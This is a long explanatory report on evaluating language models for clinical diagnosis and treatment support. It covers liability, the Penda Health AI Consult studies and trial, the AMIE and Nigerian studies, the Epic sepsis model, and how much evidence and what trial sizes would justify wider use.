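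The argument for holding developers liable is weaker when they don't control what went wrong. A hospital may connect the model to outdated records, or a doctor may use it for a purpose the developer excluded. Health Data Management's *Doctors disagree on whether AI's time savings will reach patients* (2026) reports that Carolyn Jasik of the health technology company Verily questioned whether a single AI service could fairly be held responsible for a whole clinical outcome when many organisations contribute to a patient's care. Developers facing large claims might also withdraw useful products, or keep calling them general-purpose tools and disclaim medical use. Doctors who were fully protected from liability would have less reason to check the advice.

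The AMA represents physicians, whom its proposal would protect, but its issue brief gives them responsibilities distinct from those of developers and healthcare organisations, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. In Ella's case, this could mean that the developer is liable for a dose the model calculated wrongly from correct data, the hospital for giving the model an old blood test, and the doctor for ignoring an obvious warning sign.

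The order of any reforms would matter to patients. If a state protected doctors before its courts or legislature had accepted that medical software is a product, Ella could lose her claim against the doctor without gaining one against the developer.

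## Trials of diagnosis and treatment support with real patients

Courts and regulators have had little evidence on whether a language model's advice helps patients. Some of the best evidence now comes from Penda Health, the Kenyan company whose clinicians could press a button in 2024 to get GPT-4o's advice on a patient. In 2025 researchers ran two large studies of AI Consult, a redesigned version of that tool. The first mainly measured errors in patients' records, and the second measured how patients did over the following two weeks.

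### A traffic light in the record software

AI Consult works inside the software where Penda's clinicians write their notes. The record has separate fields for the patient's complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Whenever a clinician fills in one of these fields and moves on, the software sends GPT-4o everything written so far, along with a summary of the relevant guidelines. The answer arrives in under three seconds on average and includes a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

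A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert marks a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can leave the plan unchanged. In one visit, a red alert led the clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. Clinicians had used the button in only about 60% of visits and had often ignored correct advice. Penda considered checking the plan when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained it to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Clinicians would also learn to ignore alerts if there were too many, so Penda kept red alerts for problems such as missing vital signs and relaxed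 the rules on incomplete histories.

### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. OpenAI also paid for the study and selected the 108 physicians who reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits. The reviewers didn't know that the study was about an AI tool, which limits how far OpenAI's interest could have influenced their ratings.

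The table covers the main period, which began on 1 March. The shares of visits with an error are approximate because they were calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
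| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The reviewers saw only the written record, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer would look careless to a reviewer, so part of the improvement may come from fuller notes rather than better care. This is most likely for history-taking, where errors fell the most. Reviewers of the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement scores were between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

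The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors became clear only after Penda coached clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 17% fewer history-taking errors and 14% fewer errors in choosing tests, but only 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, and the last two differences could be due to chance. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% in the comparison group, where the tool ran silently so that researchers could count the alerts clinicians would have seen. The share of visits in which clinicians with the tool triggered any red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%, so they had probably learned from it.

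Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call. Patients' behaviour can also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of the others), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

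Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and Korom and colleagues found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two of the reports were about patients who died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the comparison group and couldn't see the tool's red alerts recommending closer examination. The other was an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. The tool recommended giving oxygen, but this was early in the study, when red alerts didn't always appear on the screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

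### The randomised trial

The second study began on 22 April, four days after the first ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 to AI Consult and 51 to the same record software without it. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that all of an officer's patients were in the same group. If patients had been assigned individually, officers would have had to switch the tool on and off between consultations, and they might have applied its advice to patients in the control group. The team included Penda staff but no one from OpenAI.

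The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and measured how many had a treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failure meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as failures. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew whether a patient's officer had the tool.

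Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% interval was 0.55 to 1.08, so the results are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

The panel also reviewed 2,000 records. The odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. These are proxy outcomes, which researchers measure in place of what matters to the patient.

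Checks on particular conditions found less improvement. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever in the tool group and 79% in the control group. They were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or child malnutrition with the tool. However, spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, and GPT-4o cost about $0.04 per patient. The researchers added this cost analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

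### How the adjusted result can favour the tool

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool than without it, but the adjusted odds ratio favours the tool. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the tool group and 9% of the control group, while the Pipeline clinic saw 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as sicker patients, a group with more patients from those clinics can have more failures even if the tool helps.

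An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) | 35 of 3,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 106 of 5,000 (2.1%) | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) |

Patients do better with the tool at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients treated with it came from Clinic A. Adjustment largely removes this problem by comparing patients within the same clinic. In the example, the odds of failure are 26% lower with the tool at Clinic A and 20% lower at Clinic B, close to the 23% reduction in the trial.

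The adjusted result is therefore the better one to use. But the trial had only 196 failures across 16 clinics, so the estimate is imprecise and may depend heavily on the statistical model.

### Why treatment failures didn't clearly fall

The tool may simply not help patients. According to the trial's abstract, it "did not reduce treatment failure", but the data don't justify a claim that strong. The results don't rule out a 45% reduction, which from a failure rate of 2% would mean about nine fewer failures per 1,000 patients, for roughly $40 in model fees.

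The trial also had too few failures to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from a tool that only gives advice. They write that failures were rarer than anticipated, although the control group's rate of 2.0% matches their assumption.

Another possibility is that the tool improved care in ways that made little difference within two weeks. In the first study, reviewers found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but in the trial, treatment failed for only about one patient in 50. Many infections clear up whatever the clinician prescribes, while untreated high blood pressure may take years to cause a stroke. Recovery also depends on whether patients take their medicine and can afford to come back. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes this as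 a general difficulty for trials. The outcomes that matter most to patients have many causes besides the model's advice, so they are often not the outcomes most clearly related to it.

Clinical officers also ignored much of the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate. It then judged whether the officer had been right to follow or ignore the advice.

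| What the officer did | Alerts | Panel considered it justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 |

In 701 of the 1,000 cases, the panel judged that the officer had rejected at least part of the advice without good reason. Coaching had made clinicians respond to more alerts in the first study, but the trial offered no extra incentives to follow the advice. The panel worked from written records, though, and an officer may have known something that wasn't in them, such as that the patient couldn't afford a test.

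The control group may also have benefited from the tool. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases. Unless the researchers kept the assignments from the first study, some control officers had also used AI Consult until a few days before the trial. Clinicians in the first study had learned to avoid red alerts, and if control officers remembered how, the trial would underestimate the tool's benefit.

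The trial can't show which of these explanations are right. A larger trial would help if the problem was too few failures, but it could miss the same benefits if it also stopped after two weeks or if officers still ignored most of the advice.

### Doctors who saw the same patients

Both Kenyan studies measured quality of care partly by having doctors review the records afterwards. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared such reviews with the opinions of doctors who had examined the patients themselves.

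One study included 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025. Each patient first saw a community health worker with a three-year diploma. The health worker wrote a plan for tests and treatment, received a language model's comments on it, and could then revise the plan. A physician next examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. For most patients, the physician later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. Since nobody used the model's advice to treat patients, the study can't show whether it would have improved their health.

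After seeing the model's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they reported that the model helped them provide better care. However, the physicians found errors in about 63% of the revised plans, compared with 64% of the original ones. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a necessary medicine, but they included more tests that the physicians considered unhelpful.

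The researchers also tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infections, whether or not the health worker had requested a test. After reading the model's comments, health workers dropped 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative and one positive. In the positive case, the health worker misunderstood the model's advice to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment, and removed the test but kept the drug.

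The advice was less useful for choosing whom to test for anaemia. Health workers added 27 tests, and only one was positive. About 11% of the patients in the researchers' own screening had anaemia, so testing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases. The 15 extra tests for urinary infections also found one case. These tests cost about 50 cents each, so they might be worth the money even if few are positive, but the model didn't make health workers better at choosing whom to test.

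Health workers were also poor at separating good suggestions from bad ones. They followed about a third of the model's suggestions. Suggestions that would have brought the plan closer to the physician's made up 53% of the total and 58% of those the health workers followed.

Academic doctors then read the notes for 59 patients, mostly cases where the physician had seen serious problems or a large change between the two plans. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the error rate was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the same patients reported a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

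Much of this disagreement was about high blood pressure. The academic doctors expected more benefit than the physicians did from the treatment changes that followed the model's comments. The academic doctors had more training and may have been right. But the physicians had met the patients, and may have known that some had come about something else or were unlikely to keep taking the tablets. Abaluck and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was correct.

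This uncertainty also affects the Kenyan results. The doctors who found reductions in errors there were working from records, as was the panel that judged officers usually wrong to ignore red alerts. Doctors who had examined the patients might have seen less improvement and more good reasons for ignoring the advice.

### A chatbot that interviews patients before a visit

Agweyu and colleagues cite two randomised trials, both published in 2026, of chatbots that talk directly to patients. One chatbot was for patients moving from primary care to a specialist, and the other was designed with the local community for use in primary care.

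Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, a Google system that runs on the company's Gemini models, at a primary care clinic in Boston. AMIE interviewed 100 patients by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. It summarised each patient's account of the problem so that the patient could correct it, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

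A physician watched every conversation by video link and could stop it if it became unsafe or distressing, but never needed to. The physician added a remark three times, for example to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming.

Eight weeks later, researchers checked the records of the 98 patients who had attended their appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of them, and its first choice was right for 55. Reviewers who didn't know which treatment plans were AMIE's and which were the doctors' rated them as similarly safe and appropriate, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. Neither the patients nor their doctors saw AMIE's treatment plans.

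The diagnostic scores may be somewhat too high because doctors could read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnosis, and no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 patients. The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who couldn't use a laptop or desktop computer. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the interviews led to better care.

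Still, AMIE's results are more encouraging than those of the Oxford trial, in which people often gave chatbots incomplete information and then chose the wrong answer. AMIE was designed to ask for missing information, its users had real symptoms, and a doctor made the decisions. We can't tell from the study how much each difference contributed, but it suggests that a chatbot can be useful for preparing for a visit even if people make poor decisions when they use one alone.

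### The cost of the models' plans

*Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) found the same weakness in cost in a larger comparison. Across 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as those chosen by physicians. The study only compared recommendations on cases, so it doesn't show what would happen to spending if doctors used the models, or whether the additional tests would help patients.

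Doctors who used a model would probably not follow all of its recommendations. Suppose a physician's tests and referrals cost $100 and the model's cost $320. If the physician kept the original plan and added a third of the extra $220 in care, the total would be about $173. One third is roughly the share of suggestions that health workers followed in Nigeria, so this is only an illustration.

Instructing a model to limit testing may not be enough to prevent extra tests. Abaluck and colleagues instructed their model to avoid excessive laboratory testing, yet health workers ordered more tests for anaemia and urinary infections after reading its comments. The lower antibiotic spending in Kenya shows that a model's advice doesn't always increase costs, though that saving covered only one type of treatment.

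### Safety, quality of care and recovery

The safety results are reassuring for tools that advise a clinician. Neither Kenyan study attributed a death or serious injury to AI Consult's advice. In the randomised trial, 14 patients in the tool group and 17 in the control group died or were admitted to hospital. These numbers are too small to rule out rare harms. The studies also provide little evidence about unsupervised models, because a clinician made the treatment decisions in every study and a physician watched all of AMIE's conversations.

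Doctors who read the records in Kenya and Nigeria rated care as better when clinicians had a model's help, but the Nigerian physicians who had examined the patients found little difference. The models therefore probably improved what clinicians wrote down, while any improvement in the care itself was smaller or harder to detect.

None of these studies showed that a model helped more patients recover. The results of both Kenyan studies tended to favour the tool, with slightly fewer patients still feeling unwell in the first and an adjusted odds ratio below 1 in the second. But the studies tested the same tool at nearly the same clinics within six months, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent trials would be.

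## How much evidence would justify wider use

A hospital needs more than one study to decide whether to use a language model for diagnosis or treatment. It can gather evidence in stages, starting with tests that put no patient at risk and paying for expensive tests only if the model does well in the cheap ones.

| Stage | Question it answers | Reason to stop | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
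| Local test on past records | Is the model accurate on this hospital's patients? | It misses more serious cases than staff do now | What happens with live data |
| Silent trial | Is it still accurate on current patients, with data as they arrive? | Accuracy collapses, or answers come too late to use | What staff would do with the advice |
| Supervised pilot | Can staff use it safely in a normal working day? | Harmful advice gets past staff, or checking takes longer than the tool saves | Whether patients do better, or how common rare harms are |
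| Randomised trial | Do patients do better with the tool than without it? | The results point to harm or rule out a worthwhile benefit | Effects of later versions, or in very different clinics |
| Monitoring after launch | Does the tool stay as safe as it was? | Errors pass a limit the hospital chose beforehand | How patients would have done without the tool |

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes much the same order for software that would help choose heart-rhythm drugs. Raman and colleagues also want developers to do the cheap checks, such as comparing a small sample of real messages with those in the benchmark, before anyone pays for a trial.

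Before each stage begins, a hospital should write down what would make it stop, because people who have spent a year on a project can talk themselves into accepting a disappointing result.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic released a model that gave hospital patients a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. The model was a conventional statistical formula, not a language model. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

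Epic reported that its sepsis model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that University of Michigan researchers then tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and got an AUC of 0.63.

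In every 1,000 of those stays, about 70 patients had sepsis and the model raised an alert for about 180. Only a little over 20 of those 180 had sepsis, so the model missed roughly two thirds of the cases, and staff had to check on many patients who didn't have it.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why the two results differed. Epic used billing codes to identify who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore get credit for predicting sepsis that a doctor had already noticed. The Michigan researchers excluded alerts that came after the doctor had acted.

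A language model tested on past records can score well because the records already contain the doctor's conclusions. If the notes include "start antibiotics for presumed sepsis", the model can repeat the diagnosis without working it out. A fair test would cut off the record at the point when a doctor would have wanted advice.

A result from one hospital may not hold at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations of Epic's original sepsis model. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals could tune on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, better than the original at every site.

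Even then, the hospitals needed different settings to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's setting. By August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

### Running a model without showing its answers

A silent trial, with the model's output hidden from staff, can reveal faults that a test on past records misses, before doctors see the model's advice. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that looked for blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC was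 0.85 to 0.91 in two further sets of patients.

A silent trial of a language model takes more work, because somebody has to judge its written answers. Penda could run AI Consult silently because the tool only read what clinicians typed, but a chatbot that interviews patients can't run silently, since the patient has to see its questions. The nearest substitute is to have a clinician watch each conversation, as in the Boston study of AMIE.

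The hospital also has to decide what to do when the hidden output identifies a real emergency. In Penda's first study, the hidden alerts recommended closer examination of a patient who later died. A sensible protocol would name someone outside the treatment team to read the most serious alerts and step in, even though the trial would then no longer be completely silent.

Hospitals have little guidance on how much evidence would justify wider use. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found huge variation in how researchers run silent trials and what they measure. A good result in a silent trial doesn't prove that the tool will save time or change decisions, because clinicians haven't used it yet.

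A supervised pilot is the first chance to see how people respond to a tool. One of its most useful results is the share of harmful advice that the clinician doesn't catch. In the Kenyan clinics in 2024, that share was 58%, which would be a good reason to stop and redesign a tool before using it more widely.

### How many patients a trial needs

A trial that compares the share of patients who do badly in two groups needs roughly this many patients in each group:

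$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the failure rate without the tool and $p_2$ is the rate with it. The two $z$ values set the trial's error rates. Researchers usually choose 1.96, which gives a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

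Agweyu and colleagues wanted to detect a fall from 2% to 1% in Kenya. For that difference, the sample-size formula gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.01², or about 2,300 patients per group.

That figure assumes that every patient adds independent information. Patients who see the same clinician tend to have more similar results, so the researchers multiplied the figure by 1.5, a correction called the design effect. They also expected to lose touch with 10% of patients. These two adjustments raise the figure to 2,300 × 1.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 3,900 per group. The trial's target was slightly higher, at 9,000 patients in total.

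The number rises steeply as the expected benefit shrinks, because the difference in the denominator is squared.

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group | With clustering and 10% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,900 |
| 2.0% to 1.55% | 13,500 | 22,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 122,000 |

The middle row is close to the benefit that the Kenyan trial estimated but couldn't confirm. If AI Consult really helps that much, a trial of that size has only about a one in four chance of detecting it. Confirming it would take about 45,000 patients.

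Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still, affecting about 0.4% of the trial's control group and 0.3% of the tool group. Detecting a real difference of that size would take about 55,000 patients per group, even before allowing for clustering. This fits the simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite, which suggested that a trial of such rare events would need more than 100,000 patients. They decided not to extend their own trial.

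A benefit can be too small to detect and still be worth having. A fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8% would mean two fewer failures per 1,000 patients. GPT-4o cost about $40 per 1,000 patients in the trial, so each failure avoided would cost about $20 in model fees. Even with the added cost of training and clinicians' time, the model could be good value, but a hospital that required a statistically significant result would probably never buy it.

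### What no harm in 98 patients means

Small studies often report that nobody came to harm. If the true rate of harm is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The Boston study of AMIE followed 98 patients. If no one is harmed in a study of that size, the true rate of harm could still be about 3%, by the rule of three (3 ÷ 98). At that rate, a clinic using the tool with 10,000 patients a year would harm about 300 of them. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients, with no harm to any of them.

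In the Kenyan trial, reviewers attributed no serious events among 4,693 patients to the tool. By the rule of three, this excludes a rate of such events above about 1 in 1,600, or about 1 in 1,000 after allowing for clustering. As Agweyu and colleagues note, the trial doesn't prove that the tool is as safe as usual care.

The rule also assumes that researchers would recognise harm from the tool, which is hard when the harm comes from an omission. If a model fails to suggest a test and the patient gets worse, reviewers may reasonably blame the disease. A randomised comparison avoids this problem because it counts every bad outcome in both groups, whatever the cause, but it needs the very large numbers above to detect rare harms.

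### Better than whom?

If a model saves clinicians time or costs less, showing that patients do no worse may be enough to justify wider use. A non-inferiority trial tests this. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest worsening they would accept, and the model passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference in outcomes is better than that margin.

Suppose treatment fails for 2% of patients with usual care, and the researchers would accept no more than one extra failure per 100 patients. They would need about 3,100 patients per group, before allowing for clustering and patients lost to follow-up. If they would accept no more than one extra failure per 200, they would need about 12,300 per group.

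In the Kenyan trial, the tool's estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer failures to 1 more failure per 1,000 patients. The tool would have passed with a margin that allowed up to five extra failures per 1,000. But Agweyu and colleagues hadn't set a margin, and one chosen after seeing the results could be picked to make the tool pass.

A non-inferiority trial can also make a bad tool look safe if clinicians ignore its advice, because the two groups then receive nearly the same care and the tool easily passes. The same thing happens if clinicians in the control group pick up habits from colleagues who have the tool. In an ordinary trial, these problems would instead make a good tool look useless. Researchers running a non-inferiority trial therefore need to report how often clinicians followed the advice.

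Whether a tool seems good enough to use also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a chatbot leads 50 of every 100 patients to the right treatment, a local clinician 70 and a specialist 85, while only 20 find it without any care. The chatbot is much worse than either professional but much better than no care. A tool should be compared with the care, if any, that its patients would otherwise receive. For AI Consult, that was a clinical officer working without the tool. If a hospital wanted to use a tool instead of referring patients to specialists, the right comparator would be a specialist.

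Raman and colleagues would accept a proxy outcome if earlier evidence connects it to the real one, particularly when the real outcome would take too long or cost too much to measure. Blood pressure is a good proxy for strokes because many drug trials have shown that lowering it prevents them. A tool that helped clinicians control blood pressure wouldn't need a ten-year trial measuring strokes.

Doctors' ratings of treatment plans are useful for finding problems early, but they haven't yet been shown to be a reliable proxy for patient benefit. In Kenya, the ratings improved without a clear fall in treatment failures. For an AI scribe, clinicians' time isn't a proxy, because it is one of the outcomes the hospital is paying for, but the hospital still has to check the notes for errors.

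### How high to set the bar

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that a device is ready only when it has shown "demonstrated, durable, and equitable benefit" to patients. They looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025 and found three with results on outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission. The true number may be higher, because they relied mainly on trials linked from the FDA's pages. Most of the devices analyse images, so the count is weak evidence about language models.

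Under one proposal, developers would test a device on varied past records before clearance, study it in at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and then run a trial of at least 2,000 people at several centres to measure outcomes that matter to patients.

Whether 2,000 patients are enough depends on how common the outcome is. With 1,000 patients per group, a trial could detect a fall from 20% to 15%. If the outcome affects only 2% of patients, as in Kenya, the same trial could reliably detect only a fall to below 0.6%. The plan also calls for separate results by sex, age, race and other characteristics. In a subgroup containing a fifth of the patients, even the 20% outcome would have to fall by about half to be detected. A fixed minimum of 2,000 would therefore produce many inconclusive trials in primary care.

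Some supporters of outcome trials accept exceptions. A team with members from UC San Diego wanted regulators to put patient outcomes first, but conceded that this might not be necessary for every use of AI in healthcare (Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, 2024).

The European Society for Medical Oncology's guidance on language models for cancer care separates tools for patients, tools for clinicians and tools that work in the background, and sets different validation requirements for each. Yost and colleagues think tools that advise clinicians should face the strictest requirements, because they directly influence treatment. The FDA's discussion paper instead suggests stricter controls for patients' tools. The FDA's view is more convincing where no clinician will check the answer.

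The evidence required for a tool should scale with its risk, including how often people will use it. Suppose a tool that drafts replies causes serious harm once in 100,000 messages. If clinicians send 10 million of these messages a year, the tool will cause about 100 serious harms a year. By the rule of three, a pilot would need 300,000 messages without a serious harm to show that the rate is no higher than this. No pilot is that large, so even a low-risk tool needs monitoring once it is in wide use.

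In JAMA in April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed treating a model like a new doctor. Bergman explained the proposal in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The model would first have to match the median human candidate on all three steps of the American licensing exam and any relevant specialist exams. Clinicians would then supervise it and review its cases before it received a licence for limited tasks in a particular setting. The licence would expire after a year or two unless renewed.

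Eric Bressman and colleagues had made a similar proposal in November 2025. They would call the supervised period a "residency" and repeat the model's tests every year, according to a comparison of human and AI licensing published by Penn LDI. Developers would take on more liability as their models worked more independently.

The exam would exclude very few current models, since they already do extremely well on such questions. Most of the protection would come from the supervised period, so its length matters. If clinicians reviewed 500 cases and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be 0.6%. A doctor with that record who saw 3,000 patients in the next year might make up to 18 serious errors, while a model with the same record that advised a million patients might make up to 6,000. Every copy of the model would also tend to make the same mistakes. A supervised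 period that is long enough for a doctor is therefore too short for a widely used model, unless the licence also limits how many patients the model can serve.

Bergman's proposal does limit each licence to a defined setting, and he calls local testing "nonnegotiable", citing the Epic sepsis model.

### Where care is scarce

Waiting for evidence can also prolong delays in care. Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors, where patients wait weeks or drive for hours. He argues that helping existing doctors work faster can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, and that only systems working with little or no supervision can add enough capacity. He wants faster access to these systems under a licence, but only after they pass exams and a supervised period.

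The invented chatbot above shows when this argument works. For users who would otherwise have had no care, the chance of the right treatment rises from 20% to 50%. For those who would otherwise have seen a clinician, it falls from 70% to 50%. The chatbot does more good than harm if fewer than 60% of its users would otherwise have seen a clinician. That is probably true in a clinic with no doctor, but it may not be true of a free app available to everyone, even one designed for people without a doctor.

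Agweyu and colleagues report a shortage of physicians in sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 0.3 per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. But they also cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached the health system. For those people, a tool should be compared with the care they already get rather than with no care, and one that improves that care may do more good than one that replaces it.

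Abulibdeh and colleagues warn that poorer countries could become testing grounds for products that nobody has validated there. Others object to early unsupervised use in rich countries too. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, writes that "we should be wary" of Utah's pilot, in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions by itself.

The Kenyan trial's results support early use of tools like AI Consult, which leave the decision to a clinician. The trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If that is right, a clinic network with 100,000 visits a year would have about 500 avoidable failures for each year it waited. At the unfavourable end of the estimate, using the tool would cause about 100 extra failures a year. That risk is reasonable at clinics like Penda's, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot working alone.

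A network can also start early and still gather evidence by giving the tool to clinics in random order over several months, with the clinics still waiting as the comparison group. Penda's first study covered almost 40,000 visits in 11 weeks, so a network of that size could feasibly find 45,000 patients. Reaching them afterwards would be harder, since most patients in that study didn't answer the follow-up call.

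### When the model changes first

The Kenyan trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. It enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and the results came out in June 2026, when much stronger models were available. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better.

Two models with similar overall scores can carry very different risks, so a hospital can't assume that one is as safe as the other. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, gave nine recent models 2,005 decisions about cancer care. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview committed to unsafe actions three to five times as often as the other seven models, for example by choosing a treatment when they should have asked for a missing test result. They didn't score higher overall. The study compared different companies' models,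 not old and new versions of one model, so it doesn't show that updates make models less safe.

Some evidence from an old trial still applies to the new model. The failure rate under usual care doesn't depend on the model, and neither does the best moment to interrupt a clinician. Penda's clinicians would probably still need coaching to respond to red alerts. Evidence about the old model's errors doesn't apply to the new one, and evidence about how clinicians respond may apply only partly, because a more persuasive model could lead them to accept more of its mistakes.

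A hospital can check a new version of a model without repeating all the earlier testing. It can run the old and new models on the same stored cases and have clinicians review the ones where the advice differs. They should pay most attention to cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, since a better average score can hide them. The hospital can then run the new model alongside the old one for a few weeks without showing clinicians its advice. The four health systems in the sepsis study did the reverse, running Epic's old model in the background after the new one went live.

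A new trial is worth the cost when a change affects what the tool does, for example if it starts giving orders instead of advice. The hospital should keep comparing new versions with the one that went through the trial, because comparing each version only with its predecessor could let small declines add up. If every update could be half a percentage point worse and still pass, four updates could raise the failure rate from 2% to 4%.

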